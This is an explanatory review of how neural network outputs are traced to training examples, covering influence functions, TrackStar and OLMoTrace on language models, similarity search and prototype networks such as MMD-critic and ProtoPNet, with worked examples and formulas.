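# Explaining large neural networks by their training examples: prototypes, influence functions and the cost of scale

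## What it means to explain a model by its training examples

An example-based explanation accounts for a model's output by showing a text, image or record, usually from the model's training data. Other kinds of explanation identify parts of the input or components inside the model. The idea of explaining by example is older than today's neural networks, and a researcher with enough time can apply it exactly to a small enough model. Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text by training on enormous collections of it. Applying the idea to them takes a great deal of computation, and the results are harder to interpret.

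In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of English web text, and prompted it for facts. In one prompt, they asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the model correctly produced "Dutch". Researchers call the output being explained the query, and there are at least three ways to explain this one with examples.

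Someone could look for a similar training text, perhaps a biography that mentions both the man and the Dutch language. Or they could show a typical case: a short life of some other person from the Netherlands, which stands for the thousands of texts where a Dutch birthplace, a "van" in the surname and the Dutch language go together. Such a stand-in is a prototype. The remaining option is to name a text whose removal from the training data would have changed the output. Chang and colleagues estimated this with a scoring method called TrackStar, and the highest score in the whole collection went to a genealogical note. The note gives van Scheltema's birth in Amsterdam in 1877, his parents, his wife and his ancestors' origin in the Netherlands. It never mentions a language. (The score is a prediction. Nobody deleted the note and trained the model again.)

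A keyword search for such a rare name might well find the same note. Different methods can therefore give the same answer, but it means something different in each case. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), defines similar examples as the training items closest to the query, prototypes as items representative of a dataset or a class, and influential instances as the training items with the largest effect on the model. Similar examples help a user decide whether to trust one output. Prototypes give an overview, though Poché and colleagues note that most methods pick them without using the model, so they describe the dataset more than what the model learned from it. Only influential instances indicate what would happen if a developer changed the data.

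Suppose a second model, trained on entirely different texts, also produces "Dutch". A keyword search through C4 would return the same passages as before, although the second model never saw any of them. A correct account of influence would have to change to include only texts from the second model's training data.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

People who ask where a model got a fact usually hope for a passage that states it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for such passages for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It finds word-for-word matches between an output and the 3.2 billion training documents. When OLMo produced a sentence about the Space Needle being built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool retrieved documents containing the same words, with links to the original web pages. This is a good way to check a claim, but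 Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the documents as causes of the output. If ten documents contain the sentence and many more paraphrase it, the model may not have needed any particular one, and deleting one would probably change nothing.

A passage can also get a high influence score without stating the fact. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", with "Walt Disney" as the answer to explain, TrackStar gave its top score to a passage beginning "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw". The excerpt that Chang and colleagues print doesn't mention Disney. The passage may reinforce the pattern that places are named after people, while the connection between Disneyland and Disney comes from elsewhere. In another example, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa" when asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California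 who writes on Ethiopian affairs. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has no information about the person and guesses from the name. If so, the influential passage shows that the model had little basis for its correct answer, which a search for text stating the fact could not show.

However, some top passages are noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage was a podcast page about comics. A surprising result may reveal something about how the model generalizes, or it may be an error of the method, and it is often impossible to tell which from the passage alone.

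Chang and colleagues also measured the gap, on 5,415 factual queries. They first used a separate language model to judge whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. At least one did for 84.5 percent of the facts with BM25, a standard keyword-search score that uses no information from the model under study, and for 51.5 percent with TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. TrackStar did better on this test, with an average rise of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25.

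A smaller test used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with labels showing which sentence states which fact. By this measure, sentences that state the fact helped the model less than those TrackStar chose, raising the probability by 0.52 points compared with 0.90. But the measure records only the effect of training on a text once more at the end, and removing the text from the start could have a different effect. As the models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, but stating a fact and influencing the model did not fully coincide even in the largest model.

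### What happens in training

Defining "taught" precisely requires a few terms. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Chang and colleagues' largest model has 8 billion of them. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

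The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training repeats a simple step: take a small batch of texts, compute the gradient of their loss, and move every parameter a little in the opposite direction. In symbols, the new parameters are

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where L is the loss on the batch, ∇L its gradient and η a small number that sets the size of the step. Gradients matter a great deal for example-based explanation, because they connect texts through the model. If two texts have gradients that point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on one will tend to lower it on the other, even when the texts share few words.

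Parameters stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the network's layers produce as they turn a particular input into an output, so they change with the input. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point during training, which lets researchers study the model as it was then.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses a huge, general collection of text, and fine-tuning then continues on a smaller, more selective set, such as good answers to users' questions. For one OLMo model, Liu and colleagues count about 3.1 billion documents in pretraining and 1.7 million in everything after the last general stage, including fine-tuning. A method that can search every fine-tuning example may therefore be unable to search the pretraining data.

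### The leave-one-out effect

The natural definition of what one example contributed is a comparison between two models. Train one on the full dataset. Train the other in the same way on the same data minus one example, z. The leave-one-out effect of z on a query q is

Δ(z, q) = f(q; θ₋z) − f(q; θ),

where θ stands for the parameters after training on everything, θ₋z for the parameters after training without z, and f for whatever behaviour is of interest. Often f is the loss on the query. If the loss is higher without z, then z helped the model produce that output. If it is lower, z got in the way. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents.

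Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an example's influence can depend on the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the data and even the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. An example therefore has an influence only within a particular training run on a particular dataset. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three choices the user must also make: the behaviour to explain, the unit of data that receives the credit (a token, a document or a whole source), and the measure used to assign it. Two studies that both report "influence" may have made different choices on all three.

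The leave-one-out effect also understates the influence of redundant examples. If a thousand documents repeat a fact, removing any one of them does almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero, but removing all thousand might make the model lose the fact. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe groups of related examples whose joint effect far exceeds the sum of their individual effects. This is one reason a clear statement of a common fact can rank low on influence. The model may still have learned from a document with a low score, because the score only measures the effect of removing that document alone.

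### Where the idea comes from

Explaining a model by its training examples comes partly from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI whose programs solve a new problem by looking up a similar old one. To price a house, such a program retrieves similar houses, reuses their prices, revises the figure for any differences and retains the finished case for later. The retrieved houses also serve as the explanation. Neural networks don't provide such examples, so researchers began to pair them with case-based programs. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, date the first combinations to 1989 and the first pairs designed for explanation to 1999. In these pairs, the network predicts the price, and a separate program searches the same data for similar houses, giving size or location as much weight as the network seems to give them. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102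 search results and found only 21 distinct systems of this kind. The network does not retrieve these houses when it makes its prediction, so they explain the prediction only as far as the weights used in the search reflect what the network does.

The other root is robust statistics, which studies how much a calculation is affected when some of the data are wrong. If five measurements of a distance are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 metres, their mean is 20. Leaving out the 60 lowers the mean to 10, while the median is 10 either way. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated this sensitivity as a derivative, the rate at which the estimate changes when one possible value gets slightly more weight. For the mean, this rate is the distance between that value and the mean, which has no upper limit, while for the median it is bounded. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional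 M-estimation* (2026) recalls the classical result that leave-one-out measurements converge to this derivative, called the influence function, as the sample grows. The statisticians mostly wanted to find the points that were spoiling a fit, and the use of influence to explain individual predictions came later.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to deep learning. Koh and Liang estimated how a model's predictions would change if a given training point were removed. They used derivatives at the trained model, because retraining without each point is far too slow. One of their examples shows what this adds to a search for similar cases. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and picked a test image of a 7. A score based on pixel overlap counts every training 7 as support for the right answer.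 The influence estimate showed that some training 7s made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7, because the model treated them as very different from that image.

### Other explanations, and the problem of scale

Two other families of methods answer related questions. Feature attribution identifies which parts of the input mattered, and for the van Scheltema prompt it might highlight the "van" in the surname. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the network computes its output through its weights and activations. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, describe mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up and their own tracing of outputs to training data as top-down. The approaches are compatible. For example, thousands of Dutch biographies might have helped form an internal component that makes the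 model attend to "van", and a full explanation would include the biographies, the component and the word.

In practice, the example-based approach stands out for the amount of computation it needs. Measuring the exact leave-one-out effect of every example in a dataset of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full dataset and one with each example left out. That is feasible for a small classifier and a few thousand images. C4 has 365 million passages, so it would require about 365 million training runs, and Chang and colleagues note that even one is expensive. At one day per run, doing them one after another would take about a million years.

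Retraining the model once without each passage might not be enough. Removing one passage among hundreds of millions would probably shift a prediction only slightly, and changing the random seed can shift it too, so each run might have to be repeated many times to separate the passage's effect from chance. Methods for large models therefore avoid retraining. Text search is fast, but it doesn't measure how a passage affected the model. Gradient-based methods estimate that effect, but the estimate can be wrong.

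## Finding similar and typical examples in the training data

The example-based methods that need the least computation find training examples that resemble the query, or a handful that represent the whole dataset. They don't estimate how a training example affected the model. Resemblance can mean several things. Two texts can share words, or a network can produce similar activations for texts that share none, and searches based on these two measures can return quite different examples.

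### Nearest neighbours in activation space

Suppose a hospital uses a network to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, and a doctor wants to compare a new patient with earlier ones. The hospital runs every past patient's record through the trained network and saves the activations of one layer, usually the last hidden layer, just before the output, as a vector called an embedding. The network computes the new patient's embedding in the same way. A program then measures its distance to every stored embedding and returns the closest few patients, along with what happened to them. According to Keane and Kenny, Caruana and colleagues proposed this method for pneumonia in 1999, but gave no detailed results and didn't test it with users.

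If h(x) stands for the activations that the chosen layer produces for an input x, the usual distance between a query x and a training example x′ is

d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ = √( Σₖ (hₖ(x) − hₖ(x′))² ).

A search that compares the raw records x instead of h(x) describes the data more than the model, as Poché and colleagues point out.

The choice of layer affects which examples count as similar. In an image classifier, early layers mostly pick up edges and colours, while the last hidden layer reflects the features that separate the classes. A photo of a red car might therefore have a red apple as its neighbour in an early layer and a blue car in a late one. In a language model, each layer produces a vector for every token, so comparing texts also requires picking one vector from each text or averaging them.

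The choice of metric also affects which training example counts as most similar. Suppose a query has the embedding (2, 1) and three training examples have the embeddings (2, 2), (6, 3) and (9, 0). The distance above ranks (2, 2) first, because it is only 1 away. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths, so it ranks (6, 3) first, which points in exactly the same direction as the query. The dot product multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, so a longer vector can score higher even if its direction matches less well. It ranks (9, 0) first, with a score of 18, against 15 for (6, 3) and 6 for (2, 2).

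Case-based twins, which pair a network with a separate program that retrieves similar cases, usually keep the raw features and weight them instead:

d(x, x′) = √( Σₖ wₖ² (xₖ − x′ₖ)² ).

Keane and Kenny describe several ways to get the weights from the network. A Korean group that began this work around 1999 set one feature to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. This gives a feature the same weight for every query. But the size of the garden might matter for the price of a suburban house and hardly at all in a city centre. Nugent and Cunningham, working in Ireland in the mid-2000s, therefore calculated separate weights for each query. They made small changes to the query, collected the network's predictions for the altered versions, fitted a linear model to them, and used its coefficients as the weights. The Korean group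 found such local weights markedly better than global ones, but a later comparison that Keane and Kenny cite found little advantage.

Even with a good distance measure, the nearest example may be far from the query if the training data around the query are sparse. The user may also misunderstand why the model treats two examples as similar. In a case given by Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may think colour made them similar when the model used shape.

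### Testing the similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues compared 14 similarity measures on six datasets of images, text and tables in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). They first tested whether each measure depends on the trained model. They replaced the trained network with a randomly initialized one, ranked the training examples again, and failed any measure whose two rankings were very similar. Distances between raw inputs always fail this test because they don't use the network. Measures that used all the hidden layers at once also failed, perhaps because even an untrained network preserves much of the input's structure.

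The remaining two tests check whether the top example would seem sensible to a user. In the first, the example must belong to the class that the model predicted, because a picture of a dog would be a strange reason for predicting "cat". For the second, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained the network to distinguish only between the groups. Cats and trucks might end up in the same group, but the best match for a cat should still be a cat. The table gives the average success rates for some of the measures.

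| Measure | Model test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
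| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Dot products did badly because a few training examples had extremely long vectors and ranked highest for queries of many different classes. The influence function has the same weakness because it is also a dot product of gradients, with a correction for curvature.

The cosine between gradients did best, partly because it favors examples of the same class. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals the cosine between the two inputs times the cosine between the model's errors on them. The second cosine can be negative only when the two examples belong to different classes, which gives the measure an advantage in the same-class test. The measure requires a gradient for every training example.

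The influence function's low scores on the same-class test don't show that it estimates influence badly, because the training example with the largest effect on a prediction may belong to another class. An accurate method would then fail the test. A user who wants a believable precedent and a developer who wants to know which training examples to delete should probably use different measures.

### Typical and atypical cases

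Someone with a million new images may want an overview of them before asking about any one prediction. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples alone can't fully describe a dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and "criticisms", examples that the prototypes don't represent. In a collection of dog photos, the prototypes might be dogs on grass and the criticisms dogs in costumes.

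The method relies on a kernel κ(a, b), a function that is close to 1 when a and b are nearly identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. For n data points x and m prototypes p, the documentation of Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a software version of the method, gives the quantity to maximize as

F = (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(pᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(pᵢ, pⱼ).

The first part of F is large when the prototypes lie close to many data points. The second part lowers F when the prototypes resemble each other. For example, a dataset might contain seven photos of dogs on grass and three of dogs indoors, with a kernel that equals 1 for two photos of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Choosing one grass photo as the first prototype gives F = 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Adding another grass photo leaves F at 0.4, while adding an indoor photo raises it to 0.5, so the second prototype is an indoor photo.

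Maximizing F is the same as minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy (the MMD in the name), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Trying every possible set of prototypes would take far too long, so the program adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises F the most. With a suitable kernel, adding a given prototype later raises F by less than adding it earlier would have, and the method then always reaches at least 63 percent of the highest possible F.

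To find criticisms, the method compares how crowded the data and the prototypes are at each point x:

w(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ κ(x, xⱼ) − (1/m) Σᵢ κ(x, pᵢ).

The value of w is large and positive in regions that the prototypes underrepresent, and large and negative in regions that they overrepresent. The program picks points where w is far from zero as criticisms, with an extra term that keeps them varied. When Kim and colleagues classified new points by the label of the nearest prototype, the results were competitive with those of other selection methods. In a pilot study with human subjects, the prototypes and criticisms were useful for understanding the data.

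MMD-critic can select prototypes from raw images, without a trained model. Xplique's example code first passes the images through a layer of a network, so the prototypes are typical of the data as that network represents it. The network does not use these prototypes to make predictions, unlike networks that learn prototypes during training and use them to classify.

### Writing a prediction as a sum over training examples

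A nearest neighbour may be an example that the model hardly relied on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, therefore combine similarity with a weight for each training example. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activations of the last hidden layer, f, by a matrix Θ to get a score for each class. If training includes a penalty λ‖Θ‖² on large weights and continues until the gradient with respect to Θ is zero, then

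(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ fᵢᵀ + 2λΘ = 0,

where fᵢ is the activation vector of training example i and gᵢ is the derivative of its loss with respect to the class scores. Solving for Θ and multiplying by the query's activations f_q gives

Θ f_q = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f_q), with αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn).

The scores are now an exact sum with one term per training example. A term is large when the example resembles the query and αᵢ is large. With the usual loss, a large αᵢ means that the model still predicts that example poorly. Examples labelled with a given class raise the score for that class, and examples with other labels lower it.

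The negative terms can be more informative than the positive ones. Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier on animal photos, and it misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photos were among those that lowered the antelope score most. Each showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labeled as the other animal, so the model learned to give "antelope" a lower score in such scenes.

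Many trained networks don't satisfy the condition on the last layer, so Yeh and colleagues refit that layer to satisfy it while still reproducing the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, the refitting took about 7 seconds. Scoring the whole training set for one test image then took 0.10 seconds on average, compared with 267 seconds for the influence functions of the time. They also flipped 40 percent of the labels in a dataset of cars and horses. Checking examples in order of their weights uncovered about as many wrong labels as checking them in order of influence.

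The sum only accounts for the last layer. Training examples also shaped the earlier layers, which produce f, but the formula holds those layers fixed. Subtracting one example's term also doesn't give the prediction of a model trained without that example, because the other weights would change as well.

### Searching the text itself

With pretraining corpora, the simplest approach is to ignore the network and search for words. BM25 gives a document D a score for a query Q by adding up a contribution from each query word w:

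score(D, Q) = Σ_w IDF(w) · c(k + 1) / (c + k(1 − b + b·|D|/avg)).

Here c is the number of times w occurs in D, |D| is the document's length, avg is the average length, and k and b are constants, often around 1.2 and 0.75. The factor IDF, for inverse document frequency, rewards rare words. If n_w of N documents contain the word, a common version is

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n_w + 0.5) / (n_w + 0.5)).

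A surname that occurs in 10 of C4's 365 million passages has an IDF of about 17, and a word that occurs in half of them has 0.7, so one match on the surname outweighs many matches on common words. Each further occurrence of a word in a document adds less to the score. In a document of average length, a second occurrence raises the fraction from 1 to about 1.4, and further ones can't raise it past 2.2. For each word, a search engine keeps a list of the documents that contain it, so it can skip all the others. But BM25 can't find a paraphrase that uses different words.

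OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of OLMo models for an output's exact wording, uses a different kind of index called a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. Liu and colleagues indexed 4.6 trillion tokens this way.

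For each word in the model's output, the tool finds the longest stretch starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It does this with a single search for all the output from that word onward, which is quicker than looking up one word, then two, then three. The corpus almost never contains the whole text, but the search still ends where the text would appear in the sorted list, and one of the two entries next to that place always shares the longest opening with it.

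The tool discards matches that lie inside longer ones, then keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of output, selecting those with the lowest product of token frequencies, which tend to be long or unusual. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks all the documents by their BM25 score against the prompt and response together. Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens, and it took 4.46 seconds per response. The machine had 64 virtual CPUs, 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of solid-state disks and no graphics processors.

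An exact match can be weak evidence of where a passage came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates OLMoTrace with a model's short biography of Celine Dion and describes the result as attribution of memorized content. One of the matches is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from the biography of almost any singer. Small changes in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on copied code with renamed variables and functions, where each new name interrupted the match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method called HST on excerpts of 7 tokens. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than HST on a percentage score that is highest when the true source comes first. Liu and colleagues are also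 concerned that OLMoTrace makes copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the training data easier to find.

### What the savings give up

Building an activation index takes one forward pass (the calculation from input to output) per training example. Computing a gradient also takes a backward pass, which roughly triples the computation, but storage is the bigger problem. If a layer produces 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, the embeddings of all C4 passages fill about 3 terabytes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient for a single passage takes up 16 gigabytes, and the gradients for all of C4 would take up nearly 6 million terabytes. Influence methods therefore have to compress gradients or recompute them for new queries. Some researchers instead train embeddings to predict influence, so that a vector search can replace the gradient calculation. An ordinary activation index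 can be reused for any number of queries, but only for one network, while a text index works for every model trained on the same corpus.

The main objection to all these searches is that similarity doesn't show cause. Even a search over the model's own activations could return a text the model never saw in training, if someone added that text to the index and it resembled the query closely enough.

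Defenders of retrieval mostly make a weaker claim, that retrieved examples help show why an answer is a good one. Keane and Kenny distinguish this kind of justification from explaining how the system reached the answer. The prices of similar houses, for example, support an estimate of a house's price even if the network didn't use them. Similar examples can also help a developer find the cause of an error. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images look like 6s but are labelled 0. Those labels may well have caused the error, and correcting them and retraining the network would show whether they did.

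Liu and colleagues warn against causal readings of OLMoTrace's results, but they justify its design by the rule of thumb that training texts with the same wording are likely to be influential. The one-step training test by Chang and colleagues gives this some support, since the passages found by BM25 helped the model, though less than those found by TrackStar.

There is little evidence on whether retrieved examples help the people who see them. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, in which users had more confidence in predictions shown with similar cases than in those shown with a list of contributing features. This added confidence is an improvement only when the prediction is right, because a convincing similar case can make a wrong prediction look well supported. For an early version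 of OLMoTrace, one expert rated the top five documents in each of the 98 conversations from 0 (off topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.90, and all five together averaged 1.43. These ratings measure relevance to the conversation, not whether reading the documents would help someone catch more of the model's mistakes.

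## Networks that decide by comparison with prototypes

The prototypes that MMD-critic selects play no part in a network's predictions. Some researchers have therefore built networks that learn prototypes during training and compare every input with them as a step in calculating the prediction.

### Prototypes for whole images

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues trained a network of this kind on handwritten digits. Its encoder, a stack of ordinary layers, compresses an image of 784 pixels into a vector of 40 numbers. The next layer holds 15 prototypes, which are also vectors of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from the image's vector to each prototype. A final linear layer computes a score for each digit as a weighted sum of the 15 distances. A decoder turns vectors back into images, so people can look at the prototypes.

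The final layer receives only the image's distances to the prototypes, so the prediction must be based on them. A short distance means a close match, and the weight between a prototype and the digit it represents is usually strongly negative. An image far from every prototype of a 6 therefore gets a much lower score for "6". In one example, the three prototypes closest to a handwritten 6 all looked like 6s, and the network gave "6" a probability of 99.99 percent.

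Training minimizes a sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂.

E is the usual classification loss, and without it nothing would push the distances to predict the right digit. R is the squared difference between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. Without R, the decoder would have no reason to produce recognizable pictures, and nobody could inspect the prototypes. The other two terms connect the m prototypes p to the n training images x, where f(x) is the encoder's output:

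R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖².

R₁ pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and R₂ pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. Li and colleagues removed these terms in a second experiment, where the network classified pictures of cars into 11 viewing angles. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. Without R₂, they looked real, but some were nearly identical and together they didn't cover the whole range of images.

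Comparing images with prototypes reduced accuracy almost imperceptibly. On the digits, the network classified 99.22 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary network of similar size. On the 154 test images of cars, the two networks scored 93.5 and 94.2 percent, a difference of one image. The decoded cars all had the same average colour, which suggests that the encoder had discarded colour because it was irrelevant to the viewing angle.

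The picture of a prototype can mislead. One of the 15 digit prototypes looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". A more negative weight means that closeness to the prototype supports that digit more, so being close to this one supports "7" and "8" more than "2". A user has to read the weights to find this out.

### Prototypes for parts of an image

Birdwatchers often tell similar species apart by the head or a wing bar, details that a prototype of a whole bird can't isolate. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, whose prototypes represent parts of images. They dropped the decoder because it failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photos.

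ProtoPNet passes a photo through a convolutional network, the standard type of image network, which produces a 7 by 7 grid with one vector per cell. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. For every prototype, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 grid vectors and turns it into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps s finite when the distance is zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and one of 0.01 gives about 4.6. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 values, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photo. Chen and colleagues used 200 bird species with ten prototypes each, so a final linear layer combines 2,000 similarities into a score for each species.

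Here is a small case with invented numbers. Suppose there are only two species, the clay-colored sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, and three prototypes.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for its own species | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow, head | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, wing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

With all other weights at zero, the clay-colored sparrow scores 6.2 and Brewer's sparrow 3.6, which gives the clay-colored sparrow a probability of 93 percent. If a leaf covered the wing and its similarity fell to 0.5, the clay-colored sparrow's score would drop to 4.55 and its probability to 72 percent. A user can check every step of the calculation from the similarities to the probabilities.

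Training has three stages. The convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together first, while the final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other. Two costs join the classification loss:

cluster = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the patches z of image i and the prototypes p of its own class

separation = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over the same patches and the prototypes of all other classes.

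The cluster cost is low when every photo has a patch near one of its own species' prototypes. The separation cost is low when each photo's patches are far from the prototypes of other species, so a patch of sky or a branch makes a poor prototype.

In the next stage, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photo of the same species. Each prototype is then the network's representation of a real patch, so the explanation can show that patch. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class leads by enough.

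Finally, the program adjusts the last layer's weights. A penalty pushes the weights connecting a prototype to species other than its own towards zero, which discourages explanations such as "it's a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

ProtoPNet's effect on accuracy depends on the convolutional network it is built on. On cropped bird photos, the VGG19 version reached 78.0 percent, compared with 75.1 for the ordinary VGG19. The ResNet-152 version also reached 78.0 percent, but the ordinary ResNet-152 reached 81.5, the largest drop among the six networks tested. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, about as good as some of the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes behind each prediction.

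### What a matching patch leaves unexplained

The final sum in ProtoPNet is exact, but the similarities in it come from a deep convolutional network that is as hard to interpret as any other. Two patches can have similar vectors in that network yet look quite different to a person. According to the review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), noise and JPEG compression artefacts can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores. People barely notice such changes, so a score may depend on something that isn't visible in the two patches shown side by side.

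Even when the match looks right, a user can't tell whether colour or shape produced it, as with a nearest neighbour. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) partly addresses this by adding explanations to the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. But these explanations are made after training, which Li and colleagues had wanted to avoid because several conflicting explanations can all seem convincing.

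The location of a match is also less certain than it looks. ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matched by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photo and drawing a rectangle around the top 5 percent of values. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, but a vector deep in a convolutional network also depends on pixels outside its cell. A rectangle around the wing may therefore leave out pixels that contributed to the score.

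Later designs changed the shape of the prototypes. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes Gen-ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can span several cells, and XProtoNet, whose prototypes can match regions of varying position and size. These fit a wing or a lung better than a single cell does, but the vectors they compare can still carry information from elsewhere in the image. Unlike the network of Chen and colleagues, NP-ProtoPNet is designed to keep negative evidence, with fixed weights in the last layer. Researchers have used NP-ProtoPNet and Gen-ProtoPNet to tell COVID from pneumonia in chest X-rays, where an unreliable match could have serious consequences.

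Researchers disagree on whether people can understand such explanations. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili as evidence that people can interpret prototypes. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study to support the claim that prototype explanations are fragile when closeness inside the network doesn't match similarity in the data.

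### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction

A ProtoPNet explanation usually shows only the few prototypes most similar to the image. Soria and colleagues point out that two images can have the same explanation but get different predictions, and they give an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image A | Similarity, image B |
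|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Images A and B both score 115 for royal penguin, but A scores 47 for emperor penguin and B scores 137, so A is classified as royal and B as emperor. In both images, the best match is the royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that shows only this match would be the same for both predictions.

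An abductive explanation must meet a stricter standard, which is that every input that fits the explanation gets the same prediction. Soria and colleagues apply this standard to the network's internal vectors and call the result an Abductive Latent Explanation. In the simplest version, a program lists the prototype similarities from the highest down. Any prototype not yet listed must have a similarity between zero and the lowest one listed. For each rival class, the program fills in the missing values that most favour that rival. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is long enough. Otherwise, the program adds the next prototype.

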